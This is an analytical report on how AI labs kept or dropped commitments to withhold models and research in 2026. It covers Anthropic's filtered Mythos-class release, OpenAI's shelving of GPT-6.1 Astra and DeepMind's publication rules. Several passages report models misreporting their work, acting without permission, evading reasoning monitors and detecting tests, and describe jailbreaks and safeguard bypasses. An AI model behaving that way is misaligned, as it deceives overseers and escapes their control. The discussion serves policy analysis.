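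The delay shows that Anthropic can still hold a model back without a rule that forces it to. It came 11 days after the company completed the largest stock market launch on record, raising $81 billion. Its shares still rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not see a short delay as a disaster, although they might react differently to one without an end date.

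But Anthropic chose when to start the delay and will decide when to end it. Amodei wrote that it might last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In 2023 the company had at least written down in advance many of the conditions it would have to meet.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wanted legislation to slow development, and one option he proposed was to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do something close to this on its own, but the law would also bind its competitors.

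## Claude Mythos Preview and other models withheld in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to organizations it had chosen. It did this even though it had removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks earlier. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found most of them without human guidance, and some had survived decades of review.

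Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Deciding to withhold the model was therefore harder than withholding a specialized hacking tool, because ordinary customers want to buy the same skill. Rivals would also probably gain a similar ability as their models got better at coding, and Anthropic expected this to happen soon.

The chosen organizations joined Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers had comparable models. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, received access, along with more than 40 other groups that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic gave up most of the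 market for Mythos Preview but still planned to earn some revenue from it.

Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before done this for a model it was not offering commercially. Bostrom's warning about drawing attention to a hazard applies, since rivals and criminal groups now knew that such a model was possible. But defenders needed to know that they had to hurry, and for many unfixed flaws Anthropic published only a hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let it prove what it had found. It promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place, a clear condition that outsiders can check.

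### What Anthropic said about a later release

Anthropic was less specific about when it would release the model's abilities. It wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but said its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch new safeguards with a less risky Opus model and refine them there.

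The first statement describes a plan for one model and is not a promise. The second is a conditional goal. Readers of both could expect a similar model to reach the public, but they could not tell when, because Anthropic did not say how much progress would be enough.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. The staged release of GPT-2 had taken 264 days. (Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, so he was presumably counting from before the announcement.)

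Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The two differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be extracting its abilities to train a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers, and planned to give a few biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers.

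MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic was by then adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program's original 50 or so.

Anthropic deliberately made the public filters too broad, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they trigger in 4%, and one session in 10,000 involves an attacker. Out of a million sessions, the filters would interrupt 40,000, of which at most 100 would be attacks. Nearly all the interrupted sessions would belong to legitimate customers, so Anthropic has a constant commercial reason to narrow the filters. It said at launch that it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible.

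The tests of the filters were encouraging but incomplete. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden help) and found none. One of Anthropic's partners sent harmful hacking requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none. This test used only single requests, though, and a determined attacker would keep trying. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak after only brief testing.

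Fable 5 also gave worse help with some machine-learning research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the restriction so that the model refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. Limiting help with building highly capable AI could slow a dangerous race, but it could also hinder Anthropic's competitors, and users could hardly judge Anthropic's motive while the restriction was secret.

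### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the public release, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

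Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon report had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

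Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.

The dangerous abilities remained in a model that anyone could use, so a serious bypass of its filters could have exposed them to many people at once. But because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could switch the model off and repair the filters.

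### Access through November

| Date (2026) | General public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No model of this class | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Access suspended | Access suspended |
| 26 June | Access suspended | Government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored with a stricter filter | Wider access still under discussion with the government |
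| 6 October | Fable models with filters | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
| November | Fable 5.2, about 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.2, through programs for security and life sciences |

Some of the early limits on Fable 5 came from concerns about computing power, not danger. Anthropic was unsure it could meet demand, so it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge separately for its use.

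The safety restrictions changed more gradually. Anthropic revised the biology filters to interrupt fewer harmless requests, and in October it opened less restricted models to security professionals who could pass its checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests about hacking still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology go to the newer Opus 5, so public users still don't get the newest model's full help in either field.

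Anthropic did weaken one restriction, its data storage requirement. In June it said it would require all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. By November it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without this storage until a new system, which monitors conversations inside the customer's own infrastructure, became available. The classifiers still apply to these customers, so the added risk may be small. But Anthropic granted the exception before the replacement was ready, so the requirement counts as *openly withdrawn* in part.

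Anthropic also depends more on the filters as its other models improve. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% on a test of hacking skill, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Within months, an ability that Anthropic had limited to about 50 organizations in April was present in its ordinary products, and filters kept it from the public. This helps explain why Amodei paused new frontier releases at the end of November, when he judged those filters inadequate.

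### A condition met, or restraint worn down

Two accounts of Anthropic's public release of a Mythos-class model make it look like a reversal. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

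But Anthropic had said in April that it aimed for a wider release, and when it released a similar model in June, it did not give the public the cyber capabilities that had worried it most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is accurate in its text, but its headline is inaccurate because the model has those capabilities and Anthropic's filters stop the public from using them.

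Anthropic also did much of the work it had said was necessary. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It seems to have tried blocking filters on other models first, since it noted that Opus 4.6 had none and compared Fable 5's resistance to misuse with that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. After the Amazon report, the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

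Anthropic's condition for release was weak. In April it wrote only that it needed "to make progress" on safeguards. In June it recalled having said that it would release such abilities once its safeguards were "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which made the original condition sound much stricter than it was. Anthropic set no passing score under either wording, and decided for itself that it had met the condition.

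Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable "as soon as we could", provided it was safe, and that it accepted overly broad filters to do so. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Anthropic released Fable before the British institute had finished looking for a universal jailbreak, and a company with no commercial interest in the release might have waited.

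Anthropic could not claim that rivals had already made its caution pointless. It said in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking skills of any model. GPT-5.5 could match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but Anthropic said those were easy to find. OpenAI did not say until August that it might have a model with "critical" hacking abilities. Developers had released GPT-2 and the first Claude after competitors caught up or nearly did, but the case for releasing Fable 5 depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

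On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic met its condition. It kept the most dangerous uses restricted, and the one bypass that led to a suspension seems to have exposed little. The outcome for Mythos-class models is *completed as planned*, though the plan was so loose that it would have been hard to fail. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview itself counts as *kept* because the public never got that model. This means little in practice, since Mythos 5 was at least comparable and the public received the same underlying model with filters.

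### GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement three months later. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August.

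With these delays, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic, its main competitor, did not, although both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first and paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The delay was *completed as planned*, and OpenAI again judged its own safeguards.

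OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

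Tiered access would not have solved this problem, because a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a danger even to a careful hospital or bank. Anthropic could offer Mythos Preview to users it trusted because it had withheld the model mainly over what malicious users might do with it.

OpenAI probably gave up less by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra than the word "canceled" suggests, because customers already had a very recent model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI had also said it would concentrate on making later, even more capable models safer. Still, it gave up a finished product for a safety reason just before launch, which large AI developers have rarely done.

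### The replacement in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those in which the model works independently. However, the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

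That result is awkward because one of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 was that the model was dishonest about its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6. But OpenAI has not announced what score would have made GPT-6.1 acceptable, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or an easier one.

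OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes its good scores less reassuring. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores on such tests suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how badly GPT-6.2 behaves in ordinary use.

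Outside testing led to at least one improvement, which SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes. SecureBio, which researches biological threats, received an early version of the model on 26 October, four weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. With the external filters switched off, that version rarely refused to help users evade the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to address any new findings.

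The outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra is *kept*, since OpenAI is not known to have released it. Releasing GPT-6.2 did not contradict the decision to withhold Astra, because OpenAI had said from the start that it would move on to more capable models. But the value of withholding one model depends on whether its successor is safer, and the published evidence on that is mixed.

### The cryptography results

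Anthropic also had to decide whether to publish potentially dangerous findings from one of its models. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pause in new releases, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A computer had checked the proofs in the language Lean.

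The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100. Even 2^100 steps is far too many to carry out, so a major theoretical advance can leave encryption in practical use intact.

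A panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group examined the main result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* is dated November, so the panel must have seen the work no later than the day it was published. The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American encryption and digital signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had made its own assessment and remained confident in the standards.

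Publishing the attack looks reasonable. Nobody is known to have a quantum computer large enough to threaten real encryption, and defenders benefit from early warning because replacing a weak system may take years. Publication will also help attackers improve the method, so an outside review was a sensible precaution. Anthropic is not known to have promised to withhold these results, so publishing them broke no known commitment. It released the papers but kept the model that produced them private, so others could use this discovery but could not use the model to make more.

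Other discoveries became known that week, but their details remained secret. They concerned encryption already in use and led American officials to urge a faster switch to the new standards, although the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work.

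## Google DeepMind: stricter publication review in a commercial laboratory

Google DeepMind became more secretive while several other laboratories were relaxing their limits on publication. It published freely for about a decade, then made publication harder as competition with OpenAI grew. Its leaders had worried about dangerous AI from the beginning, so they had both safety and commercial reasons for the change, but the company has mostly cited the commercial ones.

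### Red lines and open research

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Alan Eustace, who led a group of Google executives on a visit in 2013, recalled that Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's effects on society before anyone invented it. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis told TIME that he had turned down a bigger offer from Facebook partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines.

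DeepMind's published red lines cover uses of its technology, such as weapons and surveillance, but not publication. It is also unclear who could enforce them. When Google bought DeepMind, the press reported that Google had agreed to an independent ethics board, but when TIME later asked whether the board existed, Hassabis said the matter was "all confidential". DeepMind also spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would stop any single company from controlling its AI, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended those talks in 2021.

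Google's money gave DeepMind's scientists unusual freedom. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) noted that they could pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. They published a lot of it, and according to figures in Sifted, a European technology news site, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. Only Meta and the rest of Google had more influence.

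Even then, DeepMind did not share everything. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) pointed out that DeepMind had never released the code for its chess program AlphaZero, so chess enthusiasts had to rebuild it from the paper. Another reader said the rebuilt version had since overtaken the original.

### Chinchilla and the "freeloaders"

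In early 2022 DeepMind published a paper known as Chinchilla, after the model it described. The paper showed that developers had been training large language models inefficiently and explained how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. Any well-funded laboratory, including a careless one, could use this capabilities research.

Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical for this reason. One reason for going ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to reject this kind of argument, and it looks weak here because, even if a few rivals had noticed the same thing, publishing the paper revealed it to everyone else.

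By the TIME interview, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, Hassabis was suggesting that the industry might have to end its habit of open publication. He complained of "freeloaders" who "are reading but not contributing to that information base", and said they included some countries he declined to name.

This was a forecast, and it mixed two motives. The complaint about freeloading concerns fairness and applies to harmless research as much as to dangerous research. The worry about hostile governments is closer to a safety reason, though some of Google's competitors are also based in those countries.

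Commercial pressure was already growing. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The new laboratory's main job was to build Gemini to compete with OpenAI's models.

### AlphaFold: open, closed, then partly open

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 when it published the method in 2021. It also gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as researchers had determined by experiment.

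Other scientists built on the code in ways DeepMind had not. They made it easier to use, adapted it to particular kinds of protein and ran it on a large scale. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and colleagues made a version that outsiders could retrain, and used it to study how the system handles unfamiliar shapes.

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns, announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. The system could predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time the paper in *Nature* included pseudocode, an outline of the method that a computer cannot run, but not the code or the weights. Scientists could use the system for non-commercial work through a free website, but they were limited at first to ten predictions a day, and they could not enter their own drug molecules.

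Scientists objected within hours. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He and others wrote an open letter complaining that nobody could properly test the paper's claims and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. GEN, a biotechnology publication, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. ASBMB, a society of biochemists, published an opinion piece noting that no outsiders had checked the new results, although hundreds of academic groups had verified AlphaFold 2.

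*Nature* replied that most research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies that are willing to publish. That is a fair reason to accept papers from companies, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was that a company faced a lower standard than a university.

### Who mentioned biosecurity

*Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", when deciding whether authors must share code. A reader could easily have concluded from this that DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold 3 because it was dangerous.

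By contrast, DeepMind had concluded that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released", as *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) stated on the day of the launch. The company had consulted more than 50 experts and compared the system with other tools already available, and found no material increase in risk.

The company gave a commercial reason for the limits. Pushmeet Kohli, who led its scientific research, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (The Decoder, 2024).

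DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3 while planning to offer it through a website, and some models that are safe to offer that way would be dangerous to release for download. But the main argument was that the system added little to what other tools could do, which would be just as true of a downloaded copy. Within about a week of the launch, DeepMind also agreed to release the weights to academics, without announcing any new safety finding.

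The website did have one biosecurity restriction, a block on a small number of viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues described it as a trial that might help with more powerful models later. The ban on users' own drug molecules is more ambiguous, since a tool for finding medicines can sometimes help find poisons. But the ban also protected the work Isomorphic wanted to sell, and DeepMind did not defend it on safety grounds.

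An update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) records that the company released the code and weights on 11 November 2024. According to a *Nature* report quoted by the website Human Progress, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that was more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* reported that the company was keeping the system entirely to itself. The technical report gave test results but, as Clinical Laboratory International noted, little about the design or training. Drug companies normally protect their methods in this way, so the secrecy is weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

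Biologists still disagree about how dangerous such tools are. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) explained that an attacker's biggest obstacle is turning a digital design into a working protein, and that many researchers think open tools help defenders more than attackers. DeepMind could have made a reasonable safety case for caution in 2024 but chose not to.

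### The review rules reported in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former scientists at the company. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and the company put a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

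Former staff said DeepMind was reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The company answered that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to Investing.com's summary, it was also balancing this against "strategic and competitive interests". None of these accounts of its response mentions a danger to the public.

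Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the change the end of an era of openness. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company benefits from free research, but her concern was reasonable, since DeepMind had already shared AlphaFold 3 less freely a year before the rules became public.

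### The policy in 2026

Google DeepMind is not known to have withdrawn the rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described them again in August and linked them to the laboratory's trouble keeping staff. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline had coincided with the stricter rules. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made the laboratory less attractive, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about researchers' reputations.

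The publication rules were probably not the main cause of the departures. Of those who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes its most valuable methods. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, the chance to own shares before a stock market listing, and low morale. Some disliked the shift from open-ended science to products, of which stricter review was only one part.

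The competitive pressure that encouraged secrecy has not eased. OpenAI declared its own "code red" in response to Gemini 3 in late 2025, but by August 2026 Fortune (2026) judged that Google's models could no longer compete with the best from American rivals. That same month, Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

In September Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for their own and outside researchers. The institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public. This contributes to openness, but a company can explain its research to the public and still delay the papers its competitors most want to read.

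### How an outsider could tell the motives apart

A company can withhold information for both safety and competitive reasons, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-4's design. Evidence can distinguish the two motives only if it is much more likely under one than under the other.

What a company hides can reveal more about its motives than how much it hides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks safety and competition are equally likely to be a company's main motive. If a company driven by competition has a 90% chance of hiding a new training method, and one driven by safety has an 80% chance, seeing the method hidden raises the observer's estimate for competition only from 50% to 53%. If the company instead suppresses a study in which its own product did badly, and the chances of that are 60% for a company driven by competition and 10% for one driven by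 safety, the estimate rises to 86%.

| What to look at | Suggests safety | Suggests competition |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | Dangerous results, even if they have no commercial value | Harmless results that are valuable or embarrassing |
| Who can still get access | People the company can trust, including rivals' safety staff | People who do not compete with the company |
| When secrecy ends | When defenses are ready or new tests show less danger | When the result has lost its commercial value |
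| Who decides | Safety staff with the power to say no | Managers responsible for products |

On this evidence, competition explains most of DeepMind's secrecy. A study showing that Gemini does worse than a rival would help criminals very little, and it could help customers avoid relying on Gemini where it is weak. The terms for AlphaFold 3's weights allowed academics to use them but excluded drug companies. A university laboratory isn't obviously a safer place for a sensitive model than a large drug company, but the drug company is more likely to compete with Isomorphic.

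A fixed six-month embargo also fits a competitive motive better than a safety one. A dangerous method will usually still be dangerous six months later, but six months may be a long enough head start over rivals. A short delay can serve safety if someone uses the time to prepare defenses, but there is no report that DeepMind did so.

Competition explains less well why DeepMind held back the papers about OpenAI's weaknesses, since a company that cared only about beating OpenAI might have been glad to publish them. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws, which would be a good safety reason.

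The timing of the rules also does little to show whether safety or commercial concerns motivated them. Between 2022 and 2025 AI models became more capable and more profitable, which strengthened both the safety and the commercial case for secrecy. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times may not have known every reason for a decision, and any whose papers the company had blocked are not neutral witnesses.

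Outsiders know less about who makes the decisions. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed AlphaFold 3 before the launch, but no public account describes its part in the 2025 rules. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. The move could leave safety staff with less influence over research, depending on what powers they keep.

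Employees could answer many of these questions, but their contracts may discourage them. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, citing the Washington Post, reported in November 2026 that DeepMind staff were protesting a ban on criticizing the company, which applied even after they left. Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban against former employees and had begun removing it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones.

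DeepMind could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. It could publish the number of papers it delays each year, with the reason for each delay and its length, and let an outside reviewer check a sample. The most convincing cases would be those where safety and commercial motives conflict, such as a paper that DeepMind withheld as dangerous even though publishing it would have helped Google's business.

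DeepMind never committed to restricting its publications for safety. Its growing secrecy comes closest to the label *kept for a different reason*, as with the forecast in OpenAI's Charter, although Hassabis had mentioned freeloaders as well as danger from the start. DeepMind's promise to release AlphaFold 3 to academics was *completed as planned*. Withholding the model had not been publication restraint in the strict sense, because DeepMind did so to protect a business and had said that release would be safe.

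## What weakened the commitments

Three of the 13 commitments and practices below eroded: OpenAI's promise not to withhold information for private benefit, Anthropic's assurance that it would stay behind the frontier, and Anthropic's promise to pause.

| Commitment and its form | What it withheld | Outcome | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early mission text: written promise not to "keep information private for private benefit" | Nothing (it limited secrecy) | Lapsed without announcement | None |
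| OpenAI Charter, 2018: written forecast that safety concerns would reduce publishing | Results and methods | Kept for a different reason | Competition, more than safety |
| MIRI, 2018: written rule that most results "will remain internal-only" | Results | Kept | No change |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019: published schedule with no test for stopping | Weights | Completed as planned | The schedule had ended |
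| Leahy, copy of GPT-2, 2019: public announcement | Weights | Kept | No change |
| Conjecture, 2022: detailed written policy | Ideas and methods | Kept, on thin evidence | No change |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022: plan described in private | A product | Completed as planned | The gap with public models had narrowed |
| Anthropic, frontier, 2022: private assurance, known from listeners | Its best models | Lapsed without announcement | None |
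| Anthropic, capabilities research, 2023: written description of what it "generally" does | Methods | Kept | No change |
| Anthropic, RSP, 2023: written promise to pause if safeguards fell short | New models and their training | Openly withdrawn | Rivals moving ahead, slow governments, safeguards beyond one company's reach |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models, 2026: written goal of wider release after progress on safeguards | Access | Completed as planned | Safeguards were strong enough |
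| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: announced cancellation | A model | Kept | No change |
| Google DeepMind, reported 2025: internal review rules, no public promise | Papers | Closest to kept for a different reason | Strategic and competitive interests |

All three commitments that eroded required a company to give up money indefinitely. Most of the others cost little or even made money. Withholding the first Claude may have been very expensive, but it lasted less than a year, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within 50 days.

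Thirteen cases are too few for statistics, and nine of them come from two companies. The ranking of causes below is therefore a judgment.

### Money and rivals

The need for capital and revenue explains more of these outcomes than any other cause. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) described how OpenAI's need for large outside investment gradually shifted power towards its for-profit side. When the article appeared, OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

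Commercial pressure encourages a company to release products and hide methods. If it were the main cause, companies would become less restrained about products but stay secretive about methods, and this is roughly what happened. Anthropic no longer lets rivals release first and has withdrawn its promise to pause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still keep their most valuable methods private.

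OpenAI's secrecy also spread to safety and policy research, although the company had forecast in its Charter that sharing such research would become more important. Miles Brundage, who led policy research there, said when he left in October 2024 that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Meyer also recalled that Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. Neither case involves dangerous information, so concern for OpenAI's reputation is the more likely explanation.

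MIRI shared the other organizations' fears about AI but had no investors or product. Its secrecy rule lasted, as one would expect if money weakened the others' commitments. But MIRI's research also failed, so it never had a valuable result it was tempted to release.

In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, and it promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. By 2026 it had withdrawn the promise to pause, which threatened its revenue, but kept the limit on publishing, which protected it. Different values or a different culture can't explain why it kept only one, because the same leaders made both statements in the same year, out of the same worry.

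Commercial pressure explains only part of why the commitments weakened. It seems to limit how long a company will wait more than whether it will wait at all. It had little to do with Leahy's decision or the end of the GPT-2 schedule. It also did not stop OpenAI from canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, or Anthropic from delaying new models in November 2026, when both companies had more to lose than ever. In 2024, however, OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to Meyer's sources.

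After money, rivals' releases explain the most cases. Anthropic cited them when it withdrew the promise to pause, and OpenAI cited competition when it kept GPT-4's design secret. They also explain why Anthropic released the first Claude when it did. They don't explain why OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, before it had a serious competitor in language models, or why Anthropic released Fable 5 when it believed its model was still ahead.

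Some people argue that weakened commitments spread from one company to the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The order of events fits this. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had once said that it would not release any model posing more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a risky model without comparable ones. Later that year Google DeepMind began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks in its release decisions, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The companies might have been copying one another or responding separately to the same market.

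### Causes that explain less

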